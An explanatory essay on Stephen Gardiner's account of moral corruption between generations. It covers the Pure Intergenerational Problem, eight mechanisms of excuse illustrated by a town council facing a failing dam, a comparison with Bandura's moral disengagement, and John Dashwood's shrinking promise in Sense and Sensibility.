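# How people excuse inaction on long-term risks: mechanisms of moral corruption between generations

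## How one generation can profit at the expense of later ones

Moral corruption is the distortion of moral thinking and talk that makes an unwelcome demand seem weaker than it is, or seem to disappear. This sense of "corruption", which differs from the ordinary one of bribery, comes from environmental ethics. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner used it in *A Perfect Moral Storm* (2006) to help explain why governments find it so hard to act on climate change even when they know the main facts. Climate is his main example, but he saw the same pattern elsewhere, and his paper opens with a quotation about hypocrisy in the politics of social security.

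Gardiner starts from the incentive people alive today have to take a benefit now and leave its burdens to later people, which he calls buck-passing. The later people cannot object, since most of them do not exist yet. People alive today therefore have something to gain from not thinking too clearly about what they are doing.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and a harder problem

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard model of overpollution called the Prisoner's Dilemma. It consists of two claims:

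- Each party prefers the outcome in which everyone restricts pollution to the outcome in which nobody does.
- Each party, when it has the power to decide, prefers not to restrict its own pollution, whatever the others do.

If every party follows its own interest, they all end up with a result they like less than the one they would get by cooperating. When a shared resource is at stake, this model is called the tragedy of the commons, a name Garrett Hardin gave it. Many economists and scholars of international relations treat climate change as a tragedy of the commons among countries.

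The model predicts a bad outcome, but there are known ways to avoid it. Countries that also deal with one another over trade and security can use those dealings to reward restraint and retaliate against its absence. They can also agree on penalties large enough to make free-riding unprofitable, which Hardin called "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". The lack of a world government to collect the penalties is a serious obstacle, but a practical one that every country has a reason to help remove.

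All this assumes that a country represents its citizens in perpetuity, the unborn included. Gardiner dropped the assumption. Suppose that governments favour the people now alive. The parties that matter are then generations, and to see what follows he built a simplified model, the Pure Intergenerational Problem. Its generations never overlap, and each cares only about what happens in its own time. Two claims define it:

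- **PIP1.** Almost every generation prefers the outcome in which all generations restrict pollution to the outcome in which all overpollute.
- **PIP2.** Each generation, when it has the power to decide, prefers to overpollute, whatever the others do.

The word "almost" is important, as an invented example shows. In it, each of four generations gains 10 by polluting and loses 15 for every earlier generation that polluted.

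| | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pollute | +10 | −5 | −20 | −35 |
| None pollutes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only generation 1 pollutes | +10 | −15 | −15 | −15 |

If every generation pollutes, generation 3 gains 10 from its own pollution and loses 30 from that of its two predecessors. It would be 20 better off under general restraint, so PIP1 holds for it, as it does for generations 2 and 4. PIP1 does not hold for generation 1, which would lose 10 under general restraint and gain nothing, because it has no predecessors whose pollution could harm it.

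PIP2 holds for all four generations. By the time a generation decides, its predecessors have already determined the damage it will suffer, and polluting always raises its own payoff by 10. Polluting also lowers the payoff of every later generation by 15, so Generation 1 gains 10 while the three generations after it lose a total of 45.

Once generation 1 has polluted, generation 2 will end at −5 if everyone from then on pollutes and at −15 if everyone from then on refrains, so like generation 1 it prefers general pollution. Generations 3 and 4 would much rather that restraint began with generation 2, but when generation 3's turn comes, it too will prefer general pollution (−20) to general restraint (−30). Gardiner describes this as a domino effect, in which the first generation's failure to comply leaves its successors with no reason of their own to comply.

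The usual remedies need parties who can interact with each other. Generation 2 cannot retaliate against generation 1, and generation 4 cannot pay generation 1 to keep the air clean. A fine of 11 would be enough to make pollution unprofitable, but the generations with a reason to impose it on generation 1 appear only after generation 1 has gone. Generation 1 could fine itself, but it has no self-interested reason to do so. The parties to the Pure Intergenerational Problem therefore seem unable to set up an enforcer at all, unlike the parties to a Prisoner's Dilemma, who lack one only because nobody has set it up yet.

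Some writers call this situation an "intergenerational prisoner's dilemma". Gardiner (2013), in *Reflecting on A Perfect Moral Storm*, a reply to critics of his 2011 book, objects to the name because the two problems differ in structure in ways that matter for policy. Someone who sees a Prisoner's Dilemma will look for a treaty between countries. Such a treaty may deal quite well with the harm that living people do to one another but leave later generations to bear the rest. Gardiner (2006) warns against treating success in protecting living people as evidence of interest in protecting later generations. He later called this sort of policy a "shadow solution", meaning one that seems to address the long-term problem but mainly serves the present generation.

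### Does the model fit?

Gianfranco Pellegrino thought that the model misplaces the blame. He compared the generations to rows of seats in a flat auditorium. Once the front row stands, everyone behind loses the view, and the fifth row is no worse off if the second row stands too. On this picture, only the first generation harms anyone, and it is long dead. Restraint by later generations would be kind, but fairness would not require it. In the example, everyone after generation 1 would lose 15 once, however many others polluted.

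Gardiner answered that the climate does not behave like an auditorium. How much warming later people face depends heavily on future emissions, so each generation can still make matters worse for those after it, or stop doing so. This is a good answer for climate change, but Pellegrino's picture might better suit a hazard in which a single early act does all the damage.

A more obvious difficulty is that real generations overlap. Gardiner concedes in a note that this complicates the picture, but says it does not resolve the basic problem. Suppose generations 1 and 2 overlap, and generation 2 would lose 15 from something worth 10 to generation 1. Generation 2 could offer 12 for restraint, which would leave both better off. It could also threaten to withhold the pensions and care that old people depend on. Overlap therefore brings back both bargaining and sanctions, but only for harm to people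 who are present to bargain. If the damage skips generation 2 and begins with generation 3, the two living generations have nothing to negotiate about and may even share the gains.

Much of the harm from carbon dioxide is delayed in this way. Gardiner cites estimates by David Archer, who studies the carbon cycle, that 17 to 33 per cent of the carbon from fossil fuels will still be in the atmosphere after a thousand years, and 10 to 15 per cent after ten thousand. In principle, a chain of bargains could cover longer delays, with generation 2 paying generation 1 to refrain and expecting generation 3 to reimburse it. But generation 3 would already have received the benefit, so if it were self-interested it would refuse to pay.

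Despite this difficulty, philosophers are still exploring whether reciprocity can ground duties to later people. *Why We Need Future Generations* defends direct reciprocity between generations and takes Gardiner's model as one statement of the difficulty it has to meet. Gentile and Sacconi (2026), in *Justice Across Generations*, treat the place of reciprocity in justice between generations as still debated. Even if reciprocity could ground such duties, Gardiner's point about incentives would still hold, since people can have a duty and still profit from neglecting it.

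In his 2011 book, Gardiner describes a core case in which each group takes a modest benefit and imposes very heavy burdens on all later groups. He says this is wrong on almost any moral view. One may call it unfair, reckless or callous. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total effect on welfare, will also object because the burdens far outweigh the benefits.

### Three storms at once

The Pure Intergenerational Problem is one part of what Gardiner calls a perfect moral storm, in which three obstacles to ethical action happen to coincide in the case of climate change. He took the image from Sebastian Junger's book about the *Andrea Gail*, a fishing boat caught where three storms met.

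The global storm is the problem between countries. Emissions from any one place affect people everywhere, many separate agents cause them, and no authority can enforce cuts. The rich countries that emitted most are also less exposed to the damage than poor countries, which are badly placed to hold the rich ones to account.

In the intergenerational storm, causes and effects are scattered across time, which lets each generation pass the buck to later ones. Gardiner thinks this storm dominates the others.

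The theoretical storm is that existing moral theories handle poorly the questions that matter here, including scientific uncertainty, fairness between generations, the claims of animals and nature, and the moral standing of people whose existence depends on what others do now.

The worked example is too mild in one respect, because it assigns a constant loss of 15 to each act of pollution, whereas Gardiner expects delay to increase the loss. A generation that waits invests in more fossil-fuel infrastructure, such as power stations and roads, which makes it harder for its successors to move away from fossil fuel. Delay can also harm people whom prompt action would have spared altogether. And it can push a later generation past a threshold where it must injure its own descendants to protect itself, for example by emitting still more. Gardiner suggests that a generation may act badly simply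 by leaving its successors with such a choice.

### Corruption of the understanding

Nothing described so far involves distorted thinking. A generation of complete egoists would pollute, take its 10 and feel no need to explain itself. Gardiner does not believe that people are complete egoists. In an interview with the Carnegie Council, an organisation concerned with ethics in international affairs, he said that people have intergenerational concerns and recognise that there are costs they should not impose on the future for fairly minor benefits. This concern makes corruption possible, because only people who care about the future have a use for excuses.

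Someone who does care, but who also wants the benefit, would like to go on as before without being a person who exploits those who cannot answer back. These wishes conflict, and an argument that seems to permit the conduct lets him have both. Gardiner concludes in his 2011 book, in a passage quoted in Di Paola's *Climate Change and Moral Corruption* (2013), that people in this position will find weak or deceptive arguments attractive and will examine them less closely than they should. They need not invent anything false or set out to deceive. They need only relax their standards when the conclusion is welcome, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. They can then take advantage of the future "without the unpleasantness of admitting it", as the 2006 paper puts it, to others or to themselves.

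This is a conjecture about psychology, and the paper gives no experiments to support it. In the abstract of a later talk, *Jane Austen vs Climate Economics*, Gardiner appeals to people's broad familiarity with the phenomenon. The appeal is fair, since most people have watched someone talk himself out of an obligation, but familiarity does not show how common the phenomenon is or how much of the inaction on climate it explains.

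For a definition the 2011 book turns to Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher. Di Paola reproduces it, and it has five parts. Moral corruption is

1. a tendency to rationalize, that is, to give reasons that justify a choice but did not produce it;
2. which casts doubt on whether moral claims are valid, or on how strict they are;
3. by trying to pervert both their standing and their content;
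4. with the aim of making them fit what one wants anyway;
5. and which destroys the features that made them worthy of respect.

People may doubt that they have any duty not to do grave harm to their descendants for a small gain, or accept the duty but find a great many exceptions to it. They may also treat it as a form of generosity, admirable but optional, rather than a requirement. Or they may change its content from "stop doing the harm" to "pay for a study of the harm", so that it requires nothing they did not already want to do. The fifth part is the most abstract. One way to read it is that people respect moral claims largely because such claims can bind them against their wishes, so a duty that always gives way to those wishes leaves nothing to respect, even if everyone still professes it.

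Gardiner calls this corruption of the understanding because it distorts people's grasp of the problem and of what it demands of them. A planning officer who takes a bribe knows the rule and sells an exception to it, but this kind of corruption requires no payment, and the person may sincerely believe that he is doing his duty. It also differs from plain selfishness, which means seeing the demand and declining to meet it. A selfish generation could tell its successors that it has the power and will use it as it likes. Hardly anyone says this in public, and Gardiner takes the reluctance as a sign that moral norms have some hold.

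According to the abstract of Gardiner's talk, moral corruption in its most sophisticated forms appeals to values that deserve respect. Gardiner observes that concern for today's poor, for example, can become a tempting excuse for ignoring future people altogether. It is awkward to accuse someone of this, because a person who sincerely cares about the poor and has weighed the matter honestly may say the same thing.

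He therefore directs the charge mainly at public discussion and only secondarily at individuals. He says he is more interested in how to fight corruption than in whom to blame for it, and that people who offer a bad argument need not be corrupt. A scientist may propose a measure in good faith, but a government may seize on it because it postpones something costlier, so the scientist's sincerity does little to show that the discussion is free of corruption.

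Di Paola doubts that the main problem lies in people's understanding. Gardiner himself says it begins with motives that extend only a short way in space and time. If so, clarifying the terms of the debate is only a modest achievement, because people who see their duty more clearly may still not want to do it. Di Paola also doubts that the duties are as clear as Gardiner supposes. His objection has some force, but it may underrate the role of excuses. If people partly want to do right by the future, and go along with buck-passing because an argument has made it look acceptable, then refuting that argument makes them somewhat less willing to go along. If they don't care at all, refuting it achieves nothing, and little else would work short of changing what they want.

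### The list of eight

In the 2006 paper Gardiner named eight ways in which corruption of this kind can come about:

- distraction
- complacency
- unreasonable doubt
- selective attention
- delusion
- pandering
- false witness
- hypocrisy

Gardiner introduced the eight strategies as "examples of possible strategies" and thought the list alone was probably enough for his purpose, since anyone who followed the politics of climate change would recognise many of them. The only one he explained at any length was selective attention, which means dwelling on the features of a problem that excuse inaction. He did not define the other seven, claim that the list was exhaustive, or argue that the strategies were distinct from one another. He later confirmed that he had deliberately avoided an overly precise definition of moral corruption, because he wanted to describe the problem in terms that almost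 all morally serious people could accept, whatever their moral theory. Without definitions, however, terms like "complacency" and "delusion" are easy to apply to anyone who disagrees.

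## The eight mechanisms and what separates them

Gardiner explained only selective attention in 2006, so the definitions of the other seven mechanisms below are reconstructions. They use the ordinary meanings of the words, narrowed where two would otherwise cover the same conduct. The ninth chapter of his 2011 book opens with several descriptions of moral corruption in general. Di Paola notes that not all of these can be reduced to corruption of the understanding, although Gardiner discusses little else in the rest of the chapter.

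Four questions help distinguish the mechanisms. Does the mechanism distort attention, belief, what people assert or what they do? Whom does it mislead? Does the person using it have to know the truth? Which innocent behaviour does it resemble? The last question matters most in practice, because people accused of complacency will reply that they are merely confident, and sometimes they will be right.

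Suppose a town council's engineer reports that the dam above the town will probably fail in about sixty years. A repair would cost £40 million and raise local taxes for fifteen years. It has to start within the next decade, because after that the foundations will be too weak to save. The only way to protect the town would then be to build a new dam, at £400 million in today's money, shortly before the old one fails. Few of the councillors will be alive by then. They can pay now, or they can leave their successors a bill ten times as large and the risk that nobody pays it in time. They are decent people and would be ashamed to say they do not care.

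### Distraction and selective attention

Distraction means turning attention from the problem to another matter. For example, the council receives the engineer's report on the dam but spends the evening discussing parking charges. The members don't deny anything about the dam because they never discuss it.

Distraction can look like triage, the practice of giving limited time to whatever needs it most. If the hospital roof fell in this morning, the dam can wait a month. A council doing triage has compared the two problems and can say when it will return to the dam. A distracted council takes up parking charges without making any such comparison, because they let it avoid the dam, and when that dispute ends it will find another.

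Selective attention means considering the problem but dwelling on the features that excuse inaction. Now the council spends a full evening discussing the uncertainty of the sixty-year estimate, the unfairness of paying for a dam that also protects the next town, and the treasurer's calculation. He has used a discount rate, the percentage by which economists reduce the weight of a cost for each year that it lies in the future. At 5 per cent, £400 million in sixty years counts as only about £21 million today, so waiting looks cheaper than a £40 million repair. His arithmetic is right, but nobody asks for the figure at 2 per cent, which is about £122 million, or for the number of houses below the dam.

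Gardiner's own examples are similar. Political actors stress scientific uncertainty and simple economic calculations with high discount rates, but leave out the scientific consensus and the present generation's incentive to leave the problem to later generations.

Some selection is necessary simplification, since no one can discuss everything. The engineer leaves a great deal out of her own summary, which is reasonable if the missing details would not change the decision. The omissions need explaining when the council leaves out mainly the details that favour repair.

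The council's minutes would show whether it was guilty of distraction or of selective attention. If it was distracted, the minutes don't mention the dam, and one stubborn member can correct that by putting the dam on the agenda. Under selective attention, the minutes contain pages of discussion about the dam but leave out part of the problem. This is easily mistaken for diligence, and correcting it takes someone who knows what is missing. The distinction also depends on how the problem is described. An hour on what the next town should pay is a normal part of discussing the dam, but it changes the subject if the question is what this council owes to people sixty years from now.

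In his 2013 reply to critics, Gardiner describes a related fault that concerns options more than facts, which he calls creative myopia. Someone gives strong moral reasons for an action, but it looks best only because he has already ruled out alternatives that those reasons support more strongly, and his motives for ruling them out are wrong by the same reasons. Suppose the councillors agree in private not to raise taxes, which rules out the repair. One of them then argues, with real feeling, that the town must buy flood sirens because lives are at stake. Sirens are better than nothing, but the danger to lives is a much stronger reason for the repair.

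*Vices of inattention* (2003, *Journal of Applied Philosophy*) examines why people routinely betray moral commitments they sincerely hold. It distinguishes "simple" inattention, an unmotivated lack of focus, from wilful self-deception, and treats simple inattention as at least equally important in explaining everyday moral failures. A councillor who never opened the engineer's report because it ran to 300 pages has failed in his job, but it is hard to call this corruption because he was not motivated by a wish to escape a moral demand.

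Neglect that begins innocently can become distraction. According to Quillette's *The Problem of Credulity* (2018), people often deceive themselves by turning their attention away from something uncomfortable and letting themselves forget it. The councillor puts the report in a drawer on Monday because he is busy. By Friday he has noticed that he feels better without it, so he leaves it there. He still does not know what it contains, but suspecting that he would not like it is enough for distraction.

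### Complacency, unreasonable doubt and delusion

A complacent council feels, without adequate grounds, that the problem is under control or can wait. Its members are reassured because the dam has stood for ninety years, there is a maintenance committee, and engineers usually find a solution, but nobody has asked whether the committee has any money. If somebody had asked and found a fund on course to reach £40 million within eight years, the same calm would be justified confidence. The council would still have been complacent, though lucky, if the fund existed but nobody had asked about it.

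Unlike complacency, delusion requires holding a false and comforting belief against the evidence. Complacency usually lasts because people do not look, so a complacent councillor who sees photographs of the cracks will probably start to worry. A deluded one will explain that concrete has to crack a little to relieve the pressure. A complacent councillor may have no false belief about the dam at all. He may agree that it will probably fail but remark that sixty years is a long time, without considering the ten years in which the cheap repair is still possible.

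An honest error can be as false and as comforting as a delusion. If a typist had turned 60 years into 600, the council would have relaxed with good reason, and it would have stopped relaxing when the engineer corrected the figure.

It is less clear how much of the truth a deluded person has to know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception*, philosophers have traditionally modelled self-deception on deceiving someone else. On this model, a person knows that a claim is false and intentionally gets himself to believe it. This separates self-deception from error, which is unintentional, but it also makes self-deception look barely possible. The councillor would have to believe both that the dam is failing and that it is sound, and carry out his plan to deceive himself without noticing it.

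On other accounts, the councillor has no plan to deceive himself. Fear or desire biases how he handles the evidence, and he reaches the comforting belief without ever having held the true one. This fits Gardiner's picture better, in which people scrutinize welcome arguments less than they should. It does not obviously excuse the councillor, because he had the photographs and would have studied them harder if they had supported a claim for compensation.

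Unreasonable doubt means demanding more proof for an unwelcome claim than for other claims. The council asks for a second study of the dam, then a third, though the same members relied on a four-page forecast of visitor numbers when they bought land for a marina.

The engineer did say "probably", so some of the uncertainty is real. Nor is a double standard always unreasonable, because a costly decision deserves better evidence than a cheap one. But the council has to count the cost of error in both directions. Leave aside the lives at risk and, for a moment, the discount rate. The repair costs £40 million and would save the town £400 million if the dam is in fact failing, so it is worth buying once the chance of failure exceeds 10 per cent. With a discount rate of 2 per cent the threshold is about 33 per cent. A councillor who wants to be 95 per cent sure is asking for far more than the decision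 needs. (At 5 per cent the repair would not pay even if failure were certain, which shows how much the treasurer's choice of rate was doing.)

The doubter believes that nobody knows whether the dam will fail, while the deluded councillor believes that it won't. They vote the same way but respond differently to new evidence. The doubter accepts the third study and asks for a fourth, while the deluded councillor reads the third as good news. Doubt is also much easier to defend in public, because caution about evidence is normally a virtue. Gardiner notes that the values people appeal to in corrupt reasoning include epistemic ones, the standards of good inquiry.

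*Climate dreaming*, which retells Gardiner's account, suggests that moral corruption is intellectual sloth in the service of self-interest. This description fits the complacent council very well. It fits the doubting council less well, because motivated reasoning can be hard work. That council's members have paid for three studies and searched each one for weaknesses.

### Pandering and false witness

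Pandering means telling people something because they want to hear it. The mayor assures a meeting of taxpayers that the town can keep its dam safe without any more money from them. The epigraph of Gardiner's 2006 paper, from a *Newsweek* column by Robert Samuelson, describes a "quiet clamor for hypocrisy and deception" from the public, and politicians who respond with schemes that seem to promise something for nothing.

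Pandering is hard to tell from representing voters, because a mayor is supposed to care what they want. Suppose a mayor tells residents plainly what the engineer found, and they still prefer lower taxes. If he votes accordingly, he may be wronging later residents, but he is not pandering. He would be pandering if he also adjusted his account of the facts to suit their wishes.

False witness means telling others that something is true when one knows or should know it is false. The mayor does this by telling a public inquiry that the engineer found the dam sound. A clerk who says the same thing because someone handed her the wrong file is only mistaken. Without the words "should know", officials could avoid the charge by leaving reports unread. The head of public works, who has had the report on his desk for a year, cannot plead ignorance as the clerk can.

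Pandering and false witness often coincide, as when the mayor tells a cheering crowd that the dam is sound, but each can occur without the other. Pandering depends on why the speaker says something, so he can pander with the truth. At a meeting about the dam, the mayor might talk only about how high local taxes already are, which is accurate and popular. A statement can be false witness even if the audience hates it, because false witness depends on how the statement compares with the facts and with what the speaker knew. We can test for pandering by comparing what the mayor tells taxpayers with what he tells the engineer, and for false witness by checking which documents he had read, or ought to have read, before he spoke.

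False witness fits awkwardly in a list of ways that understanding is corrupted, because a plain liar understands the problem himself. Bryan Walker's CleanTechies review of the 2011 book lists only seven mechanisms, omitting false witness. It still belongs on the list if, as Gardiner says, the main thing to protect is public discussion, because residents who believe the mayor's lies cannot see the problem properly, even if he can.

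### Hypocrisy and weakness of will

Hypocrisy means professing a standard and taking credit for it without being guided by it. The council adopts a charter for future generations, puts up a plaque and wins a regional award, but budgets nothing for the dam that year or the next. Gardiner describes a similar pattern in which governments negotiate weak global accords and then herald them as great achievements.

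People also show weakness of will, falling short of standards they really hold. For example, the council might vote sincerely for the repair but give way when a bad year squeezes the budget. Its members would be embarrassed, would not boast about the vote, and would try again.

Di Paola, citing the philosopher Richard Holton, also argues that acting against one's own judgment of what is best, which philosophers call akrasia, need not involve weakness of will. His example is a person who judges that, given climate change, having children is not the best thing to do, but who still intends to have them and to make their lives as comfortable as possible. This person's resolve has not weakened. Likewise, a councillor who thinks the dam repair is right but never meant to vote for it acts against his judgment without breaking a resolution. He becomes a hypocrite only when he starts taking credit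 for caring about the dam.

So the credit a council gets for its promises is a better guide to whether it is hypocritical or weak-willed than its failure to keep them. A weak-willed council loses reputation when people see that its budget doesn't match its words, and it usually knows that it deserves to. A hypocritical council has been benefiting from that mismatch. The hypocrite must know what he professes, but he need not notice that he ignores it, and he may sincerely admire the plaque. Weakness can also become hypocrisy through repetition, as when a council breaks the same promise every March and celebrates it every June.

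### The answers side by side

| Mechanism | What it distorts | Whom it misleads | Must the person know the truth? | Innocent behaviour it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Attention | Oneself, others or both | No, an inkling is enough | Triage |
| Complacency | Belief, and the feeling of urgency | Mainly oneself | No | Justified confidence |
| Unreasonable doubt | Belief, through the standard of proof | Oneself, others or both | No | Real uncertainty |
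| Selective attention | Attention | Oneself, others or both | No, but the omitted facts must be within reach | Necessary simplification |
| Delusion | Belief | Oneself | Disputed; probably not | Honest error |
| Pandering | Assertion | Others, with their encouragement | No, the speaker may not care | Representing voters |
| False witness | Assertion | Others | Yes, or the person should know it | Mistaken testimony |
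| Hypocrisy | Conduct, compared with what one professes | Others, and often oneself | Must know the standard, but may miss the gap | Weakness of will |

The table separates the mechanisms more cleanly than real cases do. For example, a councillor who expresses doubts in public for effect, without holding them, distorts assertion and comes close to false witness.

### How the mechanisms combine

Pandering by leaders feeds complacency in the public, and each gives the other a partial excuse for doing nothing. The mayor tells residents that the dam is being taken care of, and they relax. They have some excuse, since a mayor ought to know. At the next election, a candidate who repeats the engineer's warning sounds like a crank and loses. The mayor can then say that he is following the voters, who have shown no interest in the dam, while they continue to rely on his assurance.

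Hypocrisy can have the same effect without any false statement about the dam. Residents who see the plaque reasonably assume that whoever put it up also paid for repairs. This is one way a shadow solution can be worse than doing nothing, because the sirens and the charter use up concern that might have led people to fund the repair.

In other combinations, some of the people involved are innocent. Suppose the head of public works hides the photographs of the cracks. A conscientious councillor reads the rest of the file, finds the case for repair weak and votes against it. Her doubt is reasonable given what she has seen, but the council's doubt is unreasonable because it had the photographs. Or suppose the council spends ten years discussing only the uncertainties. A member who joins in the eleventh year may come to believe that engineers are evenly divided. Her mistake is honest, but her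 colleagues' selective attention produced it. This is a good reason for Gardiner to call the discussion corrupt before he calls any particular person corrupt.

The mechanisms can also replace one another. For nine years the council says that the evidence is too weak to justify a repair. In the tenth the evidence becomes overwhelming, and the council says that it is now too late for a repair and that a new dam is a matter for the next generation. The two excuses have little in common except that neither requires the council to spend any money. When the conclusion stays the same while the reasons for it change, it is natural to suspect that the conclusion came first. The suspicion is weaker if the reasons came from different members, since each of them may have been consistent throughout.

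### Unwarranted deference as a ninth mechanism

Some lists of this kind include unwarranted deference, which means handing one's judgment to an expert, an institution or a machine without good reason to trust it on the matter. It appears in neither Gardiner's 2006 list nor the seven items in Walker's review, so it is best treated as an addition.

There is a case for adding credulity to the list. Suppose the council asks a consultant about the dam, and his other clients include the firm contracted to maintain it. He says that the dam is fine. The council has attended to the dam and said nothing it believes to be false. It even has some evidence for its belief, since an expert vouched for the dam. But it chose the wrong person to believe. Quillette separates credulity from honest irrationality and from ignorance on roughly this ground. People who badly want to believe something may deliberately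 fail to look for reasons against it, or trust someone they have reason to be wary of.

Deference can be reasonable. Councillors cannot inspect foundations themselves, and deferring to their own engineer would have led them to make the repair. But relying on an expert is reasonable only if there is some reason to think the expert is competent on the question and free to give an unwelcome answer. Another test is whether the council would have trusted the consultant if he had recommended the repair. The council may well have doubted the engineer and deferred to the consultant in the same week, so unreasonable doubt and unwarranted deference can occur together, even though they look like opposites.

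Institutions invite deference as well. Gardiner discusses a tradition in political theory on which citizens delegate responsibilities to governments, because individuals would handle some problems badly or not at all. When this works, people may forget that they ever had the responsibilities. Anyone who has lived safely below a dam for ninety years can easily come to think of dams as something that the authorities do. But if the delegation fails, Gardiner argues, the responsibility comes back. He imagines that the whole police force of upstate New York resigns and that city, state and federal governments all fail to restore order in Albany. Other citizens would not be off the hook. They would have to press the existing institutions to do their job, or set up new ones if that proved hopeless. (He doubts that it would come to their packing rifles and policing the streets themselves.)

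Deference is often complacency that relies on someone else's judgment, but not always. A councillor who defers may be frightened and lie awake over the dam, yet still say that the judgment is not his to make. He does not feel that the problem is in hand, so the definition of complacency does not cover him. The ninth label seems worth having for people like him.

### Bandura's eight mechanisms of moral disengagement

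The psychologist Albert Bandura also listed eight mechanisms, for a slightly different purpose. He wanted to explain how people with ordinary moral standards can do serious harm without thinking badly of themselves. People normally hold back because they would reproach themselves afterwards, but he argued that something has to activate this self-reproach, and that people have many ways of preventing it. Bandura called this moral disengagement. He developed the theory to explain inhumane conduct and applied it to environmental harm in *Impeding ecological sustainability through selective moral disengagement* (Bandura, 2007).

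The eight mechanisms help people avoid self-reproach by changing how they see one of four things: their conduct, their own part in it, its effects or its victims. Council members could use all eight to excuse inaction.

| Bandura's mechanism | What a councillor might say | Nearest item in Gardiner's list |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Low taxes keep young families in the town | Selective attention |
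| Exonerative comparison | The next valley has done even less | Selective attention |
| Sanitising language | We have a policy of managed ageing | None |
| Displacement of responsibility | The water authority signs off on dams | None (unwarranted deference, if added) |
| Diffusion of responsibility | I have one vote out of twelve | None |
| Ignoring, minimising or disputing the effects | A few cellars might get wet | Distraction, complacency, unreasonable doubt or delusion |
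| Dehumanising the victims | The model assumes some population loss | None |
| Blaming the victims | Nobody has to buy a house below a dam | None |

Bandura and Gardiner overlap most on how people treat the effects of their conduct, but Gardiner makes finer distinctions there. Bandura puts ignoring a harm, minimising it and disputing it under one heading. The difference matters for a council because if it is ignoring the dam, someone needs to put the dam on the agenda, and if it is disputing the engineer's findings, someone needs to argue about the evidence.

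Diffusion of responsibility is probably the most serious gap in Gardiner's list. He treats the scattering of causes among many agents as part of the global storm, not as a strategy of corruption. Yet people often excuse their own emissions by saying that one person's share makes no difference. The excuse may be partly sound. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher whom Di Paola discusses, argues that individuals have no duty to act unilaterally against climate change, because no one acting alone can make a significant difference to it. But he adds that individuals must vote, protest and lobby so that governments act, which people who use the excuse seldom mention.

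Bandura has no separate mechanism for pandering, false witness or hypocrisy. His mechanisms quiet a person's conscience, but lying to a public inquiry, if anything, gives the mayor more to feel guilty about. Bandura does say that the mechanisms operate in social systems as well as in individuals, so a council can morally disengage as a group. But describing what a speaker does to an audience requires something like Gardiner's terms.

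The mechanisms that concern victims fit present victims better than future ones. A soldier or a factory owner may have to face the people he harms, and degrading or blaming them makes that easier. A council can leave out residents sixty years from now because they will never come to a meeting. The engineer does come, and a councillor may call her an alarmist. Bandura mentions this tactic, derogating the messengers of ecologically bad news, in the environmental version of the theory. It has the same effect as unreasonable doubt, but the councillor doesn't have to discuss her evidence.

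Bandura's labels should be applied with the same caution as Gardiner's. A council that postponed the repair to pay for a cholera hospital would also be citing a worthy purpose, and the purpose would in fact be good. Whether a justification is an excuse depends on what the council actually owed to whom, which cannot be determined from a psychological theory.

The two accounts also differ on what happens to the moral standard. In Bandura's account, people keep the standard but stop applying it to the case in front of them. The councillors still think it wrong to let people drown for the sake of lower taxes, and would say so about any other town. Under the Kantian definition that Gardiner adopts, the standard changes as well, so a councillor who has commissioned a study of the dam feels he has done his duty. A map of the flood zone with the school marked on it might unsettle a councillor who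 has merely stopped thinking about the people below the dam, but it would have much less effect on one who believes he is already protecting them.

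## How John Dashwood argued his promise down to nothing

Gardiner's main example of a duty that shrinks until it requires nothing comes from Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility* (1811). Most of the novel's second chapter is a conversation in which John Dashwood, a rich man, and his wife discuss how much to give his half-sisters. In "Jane Austen vs. Climate Economics", a chapter of his 2011 book, Gardiner compares their arguments with the ones people use about climate change.

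### The promise

Henry Dashwood inherits the Norland estate from his uncle and dies a year later. The uncle's will reserves the estate for Henry's son John, and then for John's young son Harry, so Henry can leave none of it to his second wife and their three daughters. The four women have £10,000 between them: £7,000 from Henry and £1,000 for each girl from the uncle. On his deathbed Henry asks John to look after them, and John promises to do "every thing in his power to make them comfortable".

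John can easily afford to keep his promise. Norland brings him £4,000 a year on top of an already large income. He decides to give each of his three half-sisters £1,000, which adds up to nine months' income from the estate, and he thinks about the plan for days without regretting it. Austen calls him rather cold-hearted and rather selfish but not otherwise ill-disposed. That makes him a useful example for Gardiner, because a worse man would have broken the promise without needing to be persuaded.

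The Dashwood women cannot hold John to his word. Copeland (2019) points out in *Money* that law and custom left women in Austen's society with little power over money. The Dashwood women also do not know that there is anything to contest, even though they are living in the same house while John and his wife Fanny talk. John's stepmother goes on relying on his generosity long afterwards.

### From £3,000 to fish and game

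Fanny first says that taking £3,000 from their son Harry would impoverish him dreadfully, and that half-sisters are hardly relations. Her concern for Harry shows selective attention, because the uncle's will has already secured the estate to him. She also says that Henry was probably light-headed when he made the request. This is unreasonable doubt, because she reached Norland only after the funeral and has no evidence about his state of mind. Her claim that £3,000 is half of John's fortune comes close to false witness. At the 5 per cent return she later assumes for the women's savings, Norland's £4,000 a year is equivalent to £80,000 of capital, so the gift is under 4 per cent of what Norland is worth to him.

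John says he must do something for the girls because he gave his promise. But he remarks that his father named no sum, and Fanny agrees that "something" need not be £3,000. She adds that once the girls marry, the money will be gone for good. John reflects that Harry may one day have a large family, and he halves the gift to £500 each. Fanny praises his generous spirit. This is pandering, since John has just withdrawn £1,500 and would like to hear that he is kind.

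John works out that each girl will get about £3,000 when her mother dies, and Fanny concludes that they need nothing more. John then suggests that it might be better to help their mother instead, with perhaps £100 a year for life, which is about nine days' income from Norland.

Fanny objects that if Mrs Dashwood lives fifteen years they will be "completely taken in", presumably because fifteen payments of £100 come to £1,500. She leaves out interest. At 5 per cent, £1,500 would pay £100 a year for about 28 years, so Mrs Dashwood, who is barely forty, would have to live to nearly seventy before the annuity cost more than the gift it replaced. Yet Fanny does count interest a little later, when she argues that the women will be comfortable. The couple are also inconsistent about Mrs Dashwood's lifespan. They assume she will live a very long time if they have to pay her an annuity, but they have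 already counted on her death to provide her daughters' fortunes.

Then Fanny tells a long story about her own mother, who had to pay annuities to three old servants and complained that her income was not her own. The story distracts the couple from what John promised, and by the end they are discussing how disagreeable it is to pay people twice a year. John agrees that an annuity takes away one's independence, and adds that the women would only spend more if they were sure of a larger income. He thinks a present of £50 now and then will amply discharge his promise.

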